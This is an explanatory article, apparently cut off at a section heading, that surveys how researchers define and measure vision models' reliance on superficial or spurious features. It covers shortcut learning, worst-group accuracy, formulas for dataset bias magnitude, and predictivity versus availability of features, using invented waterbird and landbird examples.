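# Taxonomies of bias in vision models' reliance on superficial features

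## What it means for a vision model to rely on a superficial feature

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an animal or a medical finding. Many of these models base their answers partly on things other than the object itself, such as the background behind an animal, the texture of a surface or a watermark in a corner. Computer scientists call this a bias. They have described many kinds of it, under names that overlap and sometimes conflict. They classify these kinds to establish which ones are the same, how to measure each one and which remedy suits it.

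The simplest case is an image classifier, which assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. The classifier is usually a neural network. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel, runs them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The arithmetic is controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Engineers train the network on images that people have labelled. They compute a loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the correct labels, and change the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss.

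A feature is any property of an image that a classifier could use to choose a label, from the curve of a duck's bill to the average brightness. Ordinary training favours whatever features help lower the loss. The network receives images and labels, which don't specify which features make something a duck.

### Why held-out images can miss the problem

Before training, engineers usually set aside a random part of the image collection as a test set. High accuracy on this set shows that the network has not merely memorised the training images. But a network that uses the wrong method can also score well, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidences.

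*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates reliance on a superficial feature with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: going by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or going by position. More pictures from the same source could not have distinguished between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes the test on held-out images but fails when the images differ systematically from the training data.

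Data that nobody designed to mislead a model can have the same effect. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, add that the problem extends to the validation images, which engineers use to choose between candidate models. If these images contain the same spurious correlation and only a handful of exceptions to it, the choice becomes unreliable.

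### A thousand bird photographs

In an invented example, a classifier has to sort 1,000 photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Of the 100 waterbirds, 50 are on water and 50 on land. Of the 900 landbirds, 50 are on water and 850 on land. Each of the four combinations of label and background is a group. The table gives invented accuracies for three classifiers. The first uses only the background and answers "waterbird" whenever it is water, the second uses both the bird and the background, and the third uses only the bird.

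| Group | Photographs | Background only | Bird and background | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 50 | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0% | 40% | 92% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0% | 60% | 92% |
| Landbird on land | 850 | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 90% | 93.7% | 92% |
| Worst group | – | 0% | 40% | 92% |

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the combination of label and superficial feature where the model does worst. Average accuracy weights each group by its size:

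average accuracy = 0.05·a₁ + 0.05·a₂ + 0.05·a₃ + 0.85·a₄

Here a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies in the order of the table, and worst-group accuracy is simply the smallest of them. Landbirds on land count seventeen times as much as any other group. That is why the classifier that mixes bird and background comes out ahead on average, although it misses most of the waterbirds on land. (Answering "landbird" every time, without any image at all, would also score 90%.)

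*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) states the contrast in terms of the loss. It defines a group g = (y, a) as a label y together with an attribute a, such as the background. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss over all groups, weighted by how common they are, whereas the worst-group loss is the highest expected loss within any single group. The ordinary objective does not include a, so it does not discourage the model from relying on a when that helps on the common groups.

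Waterbirds, a real benchmark, has the same four groups in other proportions. Its images are cut-out birds pasted onto separate landscape photographs, and the background matches the label with probability 0.95 in training and 0.5 in testing (*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, 2026). In *Say My Name* (2024), a classifier for this benchmark reached 95.69% accuracy on test images whose background agreed with the label and 47.12% on those whose background disagreed, or 71.40% overall. If the test set had kept the training proportions, the same classifier would have scored about 93%, and its reliance on the background would have been easy to miss.

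### Core, superficial and spurious features

A core feature is a visual property that belongs to the object the label names, such as webbed feet. A superficial feature is one that the intended rule for the task does not use. Backgrounds and photographers' signatures are superficial for bird classification, and so are the traces a camera leaves in a picture, the subject of *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). A superficial feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data without belonging to the object. The background is spurious in the invented photographs because half of the water scenes show a waterbird, compared with one in eighteen of the land scenes. The bird's position in the frame would be superficial but not spurious if waterbirds were equally common on the left and on the right.

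Spurious features are common. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports an average of 2.45 "bias concepts" per class across several well-known image datasets. One example is mannequins in pictures of necklaces.

Whether a feature is superficial depends on the task. Someone who wanted to classify the photographs by habitat would need the background, and the bird would be the distraction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) makes this point with the same example. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says more bluntly that nothing is a bias until people declare it one. The texture of fur, for example, belongs to the cat, so it cannot be a spurious feature of cats. But a model that identifies cats by fur texture still relies on a superficial feature if people intended it to use shape alone.

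### Three things called bias

The word "bias" can refer to a skew in the data, to a model's reliance on a feature, or to unequal error rates.

*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) separates two kinds of skew in the bird photographs. The first is class imbalance, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds nine to one. The second is that the background carries information about the label, since waterbirds make up 10% of all the photographs but 50% of those on water. Some researchers measure the gap between these two label distributions as bias magnitude.

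Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when a feature changes and everything else stays fixed. To measure reliance on the background, one would change the background of each bird image from land to water, or the reverse, and compare the model's scores. Unequal error rates can be measured by counting the mistakes in each group, without changing any images.

It is easy to run these together. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, went through 415 papers and found several that cited one kind of bias as their motivation and then addressed another. They propose two definitions. A model has Type I bias if some measure of its performance differs between two values of an attribute A, for instance error rates for women and men. It has Type II bias if its predictions Ŷ depend on the attribute:

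|P(Ŷ | A = a) − P(Ŷ | A = a′)| > 0 for some values a and a′

Type I bias corresponds to unequal error rates. Type II bias can be large even when a model does not rely on the attribute. A perfect classifier that used only the bird would answer "waterbird" for 50% of the water scenes and 5.6% of the land scenes, because those are the proportions that contain waterbirds. By the formula it has a large Type II bias, yet changing the background would not change any of its answers. The formula therefore fails as a test of what a model uses whenever the attribute correlates with the label. For demographic attributes, there may still be good reasons to want predictions independent of A.

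Each of the three can occur alone. The bird-only classifier in the table comes from skewed data, but it doesn't rely on the background or make more errors in one group than another. Real networks can behave this way too. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) describes networks trained on coloured digits, where the colour agreed with the digit in a chosen share ρ of cases. At weaker correlations the networks learned the digit, and their answers matched the colour exactly as often as the digits themselves did. When ρ reached 0.999, accuracy on the digits dropped to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) found a similar pattern with watermarks on pictures of zebras. The network kept using real features such as the eyes, and relied heavily on the watermark only as it became more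 predictive. A model's reliance on a feature therefore has to be measured separately from the skew in its training data.

For reliance alone, suppose that each of the four groups holds 250 photographs, so that the background says nothing about the label. A classifier that had picked up a habit from earlier training on other pictures might still give every bird a waterbird score 0.1 higher on water than on land. If no score crosses the line between the two answers, the error rates stay equal. (The Type II formula gives zero here, although the model does rely on the background.)

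A classifier can also make unequal errors without relying on the background. Suppose there are again 250 photographs per group, the classifier uses only the bird, and some of the waterbirds look very much like landbirds. It might then get 80% of waterbirds and 98% of landbirds right, whatever the background, because the waterbirds are harder to identify.

Even when a gap in accuracy comes from reliance on a superficial feature, the gap doesn't show what that feature is. *Attention IoU* (2025) points out that a model that struggles with waterbirds on land could be using the entire background or only particular cues. The number of mistakes might be the same in both cases.

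### Shortcut, spurious correlation, Clever Hans, confounder

Separate research communities have studied these problems under different names and, as Delzer and Bender complain, mostly cite their own work. Steinmann and colleagues offer the most useful way to reconcile the terms. They define a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. This correlation is a property of the data and the task, and it exists before anyone trains a model. In their account, a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Clever Hans behaviour is an older name for the same thing, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from the people around it.

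"Confounder" is more confusing because papers use it in two ways. In causal inference, it means a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. A bird's characteristics influence where it lives and determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so here they are the confounder. Many machine-learning papers instead call the background itself the confounder. Similarly, Delzer and Bender give each image a "confounder label" of 1 or 0 for the presence or absence of a watermark. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the causal meaning, which seems right because the two usages apply the same word to a cause and to its effect.

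The surveys also differ on what makes a correlation spurious. Jiang and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, that would exclude the background in Waterbirds, which predicts the training label 95% of the time. Steinmann and colleagues object to an earlier definition of this sort because, they argue, even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Their definition is safer because it leaves the strength of the correlation to be measured.

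### Two lines of classification

The surveys use all four terms only for features that correlate with the label. A model can also favour a feature that does not, as in the balanced collection above. Biases can therefore be sorted by how the feature relates to the label. The other way to sort them is by the level at which they appear: in single images, in single classes or across a whole dataset.

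The three levels come from separate lines of research. At the level of images, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the pictures within a class by how strongly they show spurious cues and compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. At the level of classes, *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) defines "class-feature bias" as reliance on features that correlate with only some of the classes. Work on whole datasets includes two quite different subjects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) is part of the dispute over whether networks prefer texture to shape, while *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) studies the traits that reveal which dataset an image came from. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) lists dataset bias and texture bias as separate topics. *Towards Real-world Debiasing*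 (2024) connects the dataset level to single features, not to images or classes.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) come closest to covering shape, texture and colour in one scheme, in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. They built a network with a separate branch for each feature. To compute how much a branch contributed to a class's score for an image, they multiply the branch's output V by the gradient α of the class probability with respect to V, sum the products, and set negative totals to zero: S = ReLU(Σ α·V). The average of S over the images of a class is the "class-specific bias", and the average over all classes is the "task-specific bias". For example, shape contributed most to recognising boats in one dataset, while colour contributed most overall in a dataset of birds.

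The scheme does not extend to spurious features as it stands. Ge and colleagues cut the object out of its surroundings before analysing it, so they cannot identify the background as a cause. Their higher levels are also only averages of the lowest, which can hide what happens in particular images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, mapped the regions associated with a shortcut separately for each image and grouped similar maps. Within each of five datasets, including Waterbirds, they found several recurring patterns with different error rates, which a single dataset-wide map did not represent.

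## Biases defined by a feature's correlation with the label

Most definitions of bias start from a correlation in the training data, where a feature and a label occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Researchers have expressed this idea in several formulas, which give different results for which features are biased and how strongly. The formulas use only counts of images, so they describe a dataset but don't show how a model trained on it behaves.

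### Four formulas

In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort the earlier measures into three kinds and add their own. One kind is P(feature | class), for example the share of waterbird photographs that show water. Another is P(class | feature), for example the share of water scenes that show a waterbird.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls a dataset biased if, for some attribute other than the label, the conditional entropy H(label | attribute) is close to zero and a classifier could use a rule based on that attribute. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. If the attribute is the background, the entropy for images with background a is −Σ P(y | a) ln P(y | a), summed over the labels y. This is zero if all these images have the same label and highest if all labels are equally common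 among them. H(label | background) is the average of these entropies, weighted by how common each background is.

Kuang and colleagues instead measure how far the label distribution among images with a feature departs from the label distribution overall. They call this the bias magnitude of the feature, and they compute it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

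magnitude(a) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / P(y | a)]

The table applies the formulas to five invented cases. In each, 10% of the photographs show waterbirds and 90% show landbirds. The third column of numbers gives the entropy for the images with that one feature. Entropy and divergence are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Case | P(feature given class) | P(class given feature) | Entropy | Divergence |
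|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and landbirds, background unrelated to the bird, 90% of scenes on land | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Water and waterbirds, the thousand photographs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Land and landbirds, the thousand photographs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Water and waterbirds, 100 water scenes of which 90 show waterbirds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.76 |
| A signature on ten photographs, all of waterbirds | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

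In the first case, the background is independent of the bird type, yet both conditional probabilities are 0.9, only because landbirds and land scenes are common. The share of landbirds among the water scenes is also 0.9. A useful measure has to account for the overall label distribution. The divergence does, so it is zero in this case.

In the fourth case, water reverses the label distribution, from 10% waterbirds to 90%. The first three measures give the same values as in the first case. Entropy depends only on how uneven a distribution is, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) have the same entropy. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76 nats.

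Kuang and colleagues use this argument against conditional entropy in general, but it works only against the entropy for a single background. The average entropy over both backgrounds is 0.33 nats in the first case and 0.09 in the fourth, because hardly any waterbirds remain among the land scenes. Subtracting this average from the labels' overall entropy gives the mutual information, which is zero only if the background and the label are independent.

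The averaged version has two other faults. First, Nam and colleagues compare it with zero rather than with the entropy of the labels. If 99% of the birds were landbirds and the background were unrelated to the type of bird, the conditional entropy would be 0.06 nats, which looks like a strong bias. Second, it gives only one number per attribute, which is 0.26 nats for the thousand photographs and doesn't show the difference between water and land backgrounds.

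The signature example shows why the direction of the conditional probability matters. Only a tenth of the waterbird photographs have a signature, but when one is present, it predicts the label with certainty. Kuang and colleagues argue for conditioning on the feature because the model is given the feature and has to predict the class.

The same case shows a weakness in their formula, which gives an infinite divergence whenever some class never occurs with the feature. A smudge on two photographs, both of landbirds, would also get an infinite magnitude, although two photographs picked at random would both show landbirds 81% of the time. Swapping the two distributions in the formula keeps the result finite (2.3 nats for the signature), but it also changes the other values, for example from 0.37 to 0.51 for water. Anyone who applies the measure to rare features needs to smooth the probabilities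 or test whether the correlation could be due to chance.

### Why the rare background is biased and the common one is not

To describe a whole dataset, Kuang and colleagues add up the shares of images whose features exceed a chosen magnitude θ. This is the bias prevalence:

prevalence = Σ P(a), over all features a with magnitude(a) > θ

With a threshold of 0.1, water counts as biased in the thousand photographs and land does not. Since a tenth of the photographs show water, the prevalence is 0.1. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.01, both backgrounds count as biased and the prevalence is 1, while at 0.4 neither does and the prevalence is 0.

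Land has such a small magnitude because 90% of the photographs show it. The overall label distribution is an average of the distributions on land and on water, weighted by their frequencies, so it can't be far from the distribution on land. The two departures are tied together:

P(landbird | land) − P(landbird) = [P(water) / P(land)] × [P(waterbird | water) − P(waterbird)]

Water raises the share of waterbirds by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5. Land therefore raises the share of landbirds by 0.4 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.044. Most of the photographs were taken on land, so knowing that one of them was adds very little information about the type of bird.

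Kuang and colleagues prove two results for two classes and two backgrounds. Their proofs replace the divergence with a simpler quantity, the rise in the probability of the favoured class divided by the largest possible rise. First, both backgrounds can come close to the maximum only if the share of water scenes is close to the share of waterbirds. If half of the photographs were on water and only a tenth showed waterbirds, at most a fifth of the water scenes could contain one, so water could never be a good sign of a waterbird. Second, if the two shares are equal and waterbirds and water scenes become rarer together, with the simpler quantity held fixed, the divergence for water rises towards a limit and the divergence for land falls to zero. Both backgrounds can therefore be strongly biased only if both classes and both backgrounds are fairly common.

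The simpler quantity doesn't always agree with the divergence, however. In the thousand photographs, the rise is 0.4 out of a possible 0.9 for water and 0.044 out of a possible 0.1 for land. Both are 44% of the maximum, so by this standard the two backgrounds are equally biased. The better standard depends on the purpose, since the divergence measures how much the background changes the odds, while the ratio measures how close the background comes to determining the label.

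### Benchmarks and ordinary data

Benchmarks for this problem usually pair every value of the superficial feature with one class. In coloured digits, each colour goes with one digit, typically in more than 95% of the images. Every image then has a biased feature, so Kuang and colleagues find a prevalence of 1 for the existing benchmarks. They compare these with two datasets that nobody designed to be biased. COCO is a large collection of photographs from the internet, in which skateboards appear disproportionately with men. COMPAS is a table of risk scores that a commercial program gave to convicted criminals, and the scores correlate with race. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS.

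If that pattern is typical, most images in ordinary data have no biased feature at all, so benchmarks test an unusual situation. A method that does well on coloured digits may depend on every image having one. There is also evidence that results don't carry over from one benchmark to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores and found that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a benchmark of everyday objects, plants and animals in different settings.

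But the evidence that ordinary image collections have low prevalence is limited. The comparison covers one pair of attributes in one image collection, plus a table. Kuang and colleagues also plotted CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and found that heavy makeup and gender follow the same pattern as in the designed benchmarks. The meanings of "low" and "high" also vary. For their experiments, they built a "low magnitude, low prevalence" set of coloured digits, in which each of ten colours goes with its digit half the time. By their formula, each colour has a magnitude of about 0.37, the same as water in the bird photographs. At the threshold they used for COCO, the prevalence of this set would be 1.

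### How the skew enters training

*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* attributes the harm from dataset bias to the average loss that training minimises. It splits an image into a class attribute u, such as a bird's appearance, and another attribute b, such as the background. The loss is then an average over images drawn in two steps, first a background with probability p(b) and then a bird with probability p(u | b). The dataset is biased if p(u | b) differs from p(u).

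Only 50 of the 900 land scenes in the bird example show waterbirds, so mistakes on them add little to the average loss. Dividing the loss on each image by p(u | b) would count waterbirds on land 18 times each, landbirds on land 1.06 times, and both kinds of bird on water twice. Waterbirds and landbirds would then have equal total weight on each background, which removes both the correlation and the class imbalance.

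The same weights appear in causal inference, where statisticians use them to estimate what would happen if they could set one variable themselves. Here the quantity of interest is the probability of a label y if someone inserted a bird into scenes without regard to where it normally lives:

p(y | do(u)) = Σ p(b) · p(y | u, b), summed over the backgrounds b

The weighted loss is an upper bound on the corresponding loss for this quantity, and the two are equal if the model gives the same answer for a given bird on every background. The method needs every combination of bird and background to occur at least sometimes. It would fail with the signature because there are no signed photographs of landbirds to weight more heavily.

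The paper concludes that a model trained on such data "inherently incorporates" the correlation. This is too strong. If the bird alone determines the label, a classifier that always identifies the bird correctly has the lowest possible loss with or without the weights. The skew changes how much each kind of mistake adds to the average loss, but not which classifier is best. Whether a network learns this classifier depends on how much data it has and how hard the bird is to recognise.

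### Correlations that a model does not use

Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping the task. They trained a network to name coloured digits when 99% of the training images had the colour associated with their digit. It reached 50.34% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.41% for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, the correlation barely affected accuracy, which was 99.97% with it and 100% without it. For pictures of objects with artificial corruptions, such as noise, the correlation lowered accuracy from 80.00% to 22.72% for naming the object, but only from 99.62% to 98.34% for naming the corruption.

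Nam and colleagues call the harmful direction "malignant" and the harmless one "benign", and they explain the difference by which attribute is easier to learn. None of the four formulas can capture this difference, because each colour indicates its digit about as reliably as each digit indicates its colour. The formulas therefore give practically the same values in both directions.

Bell and colleagues make the same objection to mutual information. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, the recorded background labels would correlate just as strongly with the bird labels, but a model could not use the backgrounds to predict the bird labels. They also built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. The continent correlates with the label, but a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network predicted the continent no better than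 chance.

As an alternative they propose a number K that depends on a model. They train one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the small groups, and compare how probable each considers the correct labels in the worst group:

K = ln [P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network)]

K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.22 for the animals and plants. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered K, and adding noise to the birds raised it, as it should. But K compares two trained networks and never changes the background of an image, so it measures how much the correlation adds to the difficulty of the task, not how much a network relies on the background. K also requires background labels, and it became less informative when Bell and colleagues made some of them wrong.

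The most direct test of whether models use the features that correlate with labels comes from work on text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) define an artifact as a feature *a* in a dataset for which P(y | a) ≠ P(y), where *y* is the label. They rewrite sentences to remove the feature while keeping the meaning, then check whether the classifier's answer changes. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten features that correlated with the label, the language model BERT used nine and its successor RoBERTa used six. One feature that neither model used had an odds ratio of 10, meaning that the odds of its associated label were ten times as high with the feature as without it.

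The strength of a correlation still matters. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans, and found that the networks' reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly it correlated with the label in the data.

### Correlated features that are good evidence

A more basic limitation of all four formulas is that they don't distinguish core features from spurious ones. Webbed feet, for example, also change the probability that a bird is a waterbird, so they have a large bias magnitude. Someone has to decide beforehand which features to put into the formulas.

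A background can be legitimate evidence. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the bird's outline is only twice as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. If new photographs come in the same proportions as the thousand, the bird has a 67% chance of being a waterbird when the background is water and an 11% chance when it is land. A classifier that ignored the background would make more mistakes on such pictures. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water, from those that arise only through the way people collected the data, such as a photographer's signature. They count both as spurious when the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics.

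Bell and Wang (2024) go further in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, arguing that spuriousness mostly reflects what a developer wants. One of their examples is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It shows an angler posing with a catch and is labelled "tench", a kind of fish. The angler counts as irrelevant only because the photograph must have a single label and "angler" is not one of the available labels.

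A review of 287 papers on the subject examined why researchers object to a correlation. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data; in 36%, that it was irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it was harmful; and in 18%, that a person would not use it. A paper could count in more than one category. Two formal conditions are meant to make these objections precise.

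### A causal condition

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause rather than from a causal link between the two variables. *Discover and Cure* (2023) applies this idea to images, defining spurious attributes as those that correlate with the true label in the training data but are not causally related to it. For example, if most of the cat pictures were taken in bedrooms, a bed would be a spurious attribute, however strongly it correlated with the label "cat", because its presence doesn't make an animal a cat.

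The causal condition is hard to apply. On a common view, a relationship is causal if changing one variable changes the other, but the variables in a fixed collection of photographs can't be changed. Only 12 of the 287 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. The condition may also exclude useful correlations. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night and the height of the tide correlate because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, so someone could use it to predict tides fairly well.

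### A condition on the test data

The more popular approach is to call a correlation spurious if it changes between training and use. *Discover and Cure* adds this to its causal condition and, for practical purposes, looks for attributes that correlate with the label in some environments but not in others. Several papers turn the idea into formulas, which differ in what has to stay fixed.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) requires that two attributes correlate in the training data and are independent in the test data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides each image into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the distribution of the spurious part changes while that of the core part stays the same. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022), only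 the frequency of each spurious attribute within a class changes. The share of each class and the range of images within each combination of class and spurious attribute stay fixed.

In this last version, only the sizes of the groups change. The images within each group stay the same, so a classifier's accuracy on each group does too. The hypothetical classifier that used both bird and background was right on 93.7% of the thousand photographs. If only a tenth of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds in new photographs were on water, its overall accuracy would fall to 76%, while the classifier that used only the bird would stay at 92%. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on overall accuracy under any such change.

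The correlation between a feature and the label can also reverse from one data source to another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on coloured digits from several sources, one of which reversed the usual relationship between colour and label. Standard methods kept high accuracy where the usual relationship held but did poorly where it reversed. Adding another source with the usual relationship did not close this gap in accuracy, but adding one with a reversed relationship nearly did. Data from several sources therefore help a model discard an unstable correlation only if the correlation varies among those sources.

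The weak point of the condition is the choice of test data. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify which new situations a correlation must hold in. Requiring it to hold in all of them would rule out every correlation, even the one between webbed feet and waterbirds, because someone could always assemble images in which it fails. The same background might count as spurious if the test photographs come from another continent but not if they come from another city.

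A correlation can be objectionable even if it persists. If a pneumonia classifier were used only at the hospitals that supplied its training scans, the metal token on the scans might keep predicting the disease for years. The token would then not be spurious under the test-data condition, but a doctor would still object to a diagnosis based on it, because the token has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. That objection rests on relevance to the task, the criterion that Steinmann and colleagues use, and comparing training and test distributions cannot replace that criterion.

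## Relying on a feature more than its predictive value warrants

Nam and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits showed that the strength of a correlation can't by itself explain how much a network uses a feature. Researchers now distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the image, regardless of its predictivity. If the predictivity of each feature is known, researchers can work out how much weight it deserves and count only the excess as bias.

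### Easy features and reliable features

The idea came from experiments by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?* They made pictures of shapes in various colours and textures and trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify them. In some versions two features predicted the label perfectly, so the network could have used either. They then trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the network's internal values. It read colour more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture (other researchers have reported the opposite order for texture and shape in networks trained on photographs). Untrained networks already showed the same ranking. Training sometimes made the feature that was harder to read even harder to read, although it predicted the label perfectly.

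A network may represent a feature without using it, so Hermann and Lampinen also tested which features a network uses. Their inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature, which required a nonlinear combination of the entries. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

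If the two features err independently, the best rule is to follow the hard feature whenever they disagree. The network therefore relied on the easy feature more than its predictive value warranted. But it had only 256 training examples, and it may have preferred the easy feature partly because the harder rule is difficult to learn from so few.

### Data with a known best classifier

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) constructed data for *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* in which they could set predictivity and availability separately and compute the best possible classifier. Each example has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. "Core" here means only the more predictive of the two, since the data don't depict an object that the feature could belong to. In the bird photographs, z_s might be how blue the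 scene is and z_c how much the bill looks like a duck's.

Within each class, both numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Their means are yμ_s and yμ_c, so a larger μ puts the two classes further apart. A classifier that used only the sign of one of these numbers would be right with probability

ρ = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below μ. This probability is the feature's predictivity. A mean of 1.28 gives 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85. The two numbers also have a correlation σ within each class, as they would if glare made a scene look bluer and a bill look flatter at the same time. In most of the experiments σ was 0.6.

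The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c are the amplification of each feature, and a large value represents a feature that is strong or repeated in many places. Amplification doesn't change how well a feature predicts the label, so it wouldn't affect an ideal classifier. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by nesting, which means they passed a feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to x, so that a model had to undo more steps to recover it.

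### How much weight the weaker feature deserves

For data of this kind, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes adds up the two hidden numbers with certain weights and answers with the sign of the sum. The weights are proportional to

w_s = μ_s − σμ_c and w_c = μ_c − σμ_s

The table follows from these formulas, with a core predictivity of 0.9 and σ = 0.6. The core feature alone would give 90% accuracy.

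| Predictivity of the shortcut | Its optimal weight, as a multiple of the core feature's | Accuracy of the optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 92.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 90.7% |
| 0.78 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.70 | −0.25 | 90.6% |

At 0.85, a classifier that ignored the shortcut would make slightly more mistakes than necessary. Below about 0.78, the best weight for the shortcut is negative, because the blueness of a scene would then be mostly a sign of glare, and subtracting it would correct the reading of the bill.

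Hermann and colleagues justify their baseline by noting that some reliance on the shortcut is optimal when the two features correlate within classes. Some reliance is also optimal without that correlation. When σ = 0, the optimal weights are μ_s and μ_c, and a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 would have 0.81 times the weight of the core feature. Correlation lowers the shortcut's weight because the two features then share some of their errors.

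### Measuring the excess

To measure what a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues present it with 900 probes, which combine 30 evenly spaced values of z_s with 30 of z_c. The values run from three times the negative class mean to three times the positive one. Because the grid covers all combinations evenly, the two features are unrelated in it. If ŷ is the network's answer to a probe, −1 or +1, and n is the number of probes, then

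reliance = (1/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. (The published formula has 2/n, which would give a range of −2 to 2 with these answers, although the stated range is −1 to 1. It gives the stated range if the answers are coded as 0 and 1, and the two versions are then identical.) The shortcut bias is the difference from the optimal classifier:

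shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

They estimate the optimal classifier by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the best weighted sum for data like these.

A positive shortcut bias doesn't necessarily mean a network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.7, so a network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and a bias of 0.7. The bias can also exceed the stated maximum of 1. At a predictivity of 0.78, the optimal reliance is −1, and a network that used only the shortcut would have a bias of 2.

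The absolute values in the formula are a more serious problem because they hide the direction in which a network uses a feature. At a predictivity of 0.7, the optimal classifier subtracts a quarter of the shortcut. A network that added a quarter instead would be right 88.7% of the time rather than 90.6%, but its measured shortcut bias would still be zero. The experiments included shortcuts this weak, so the measure may understate the bias for them.

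### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

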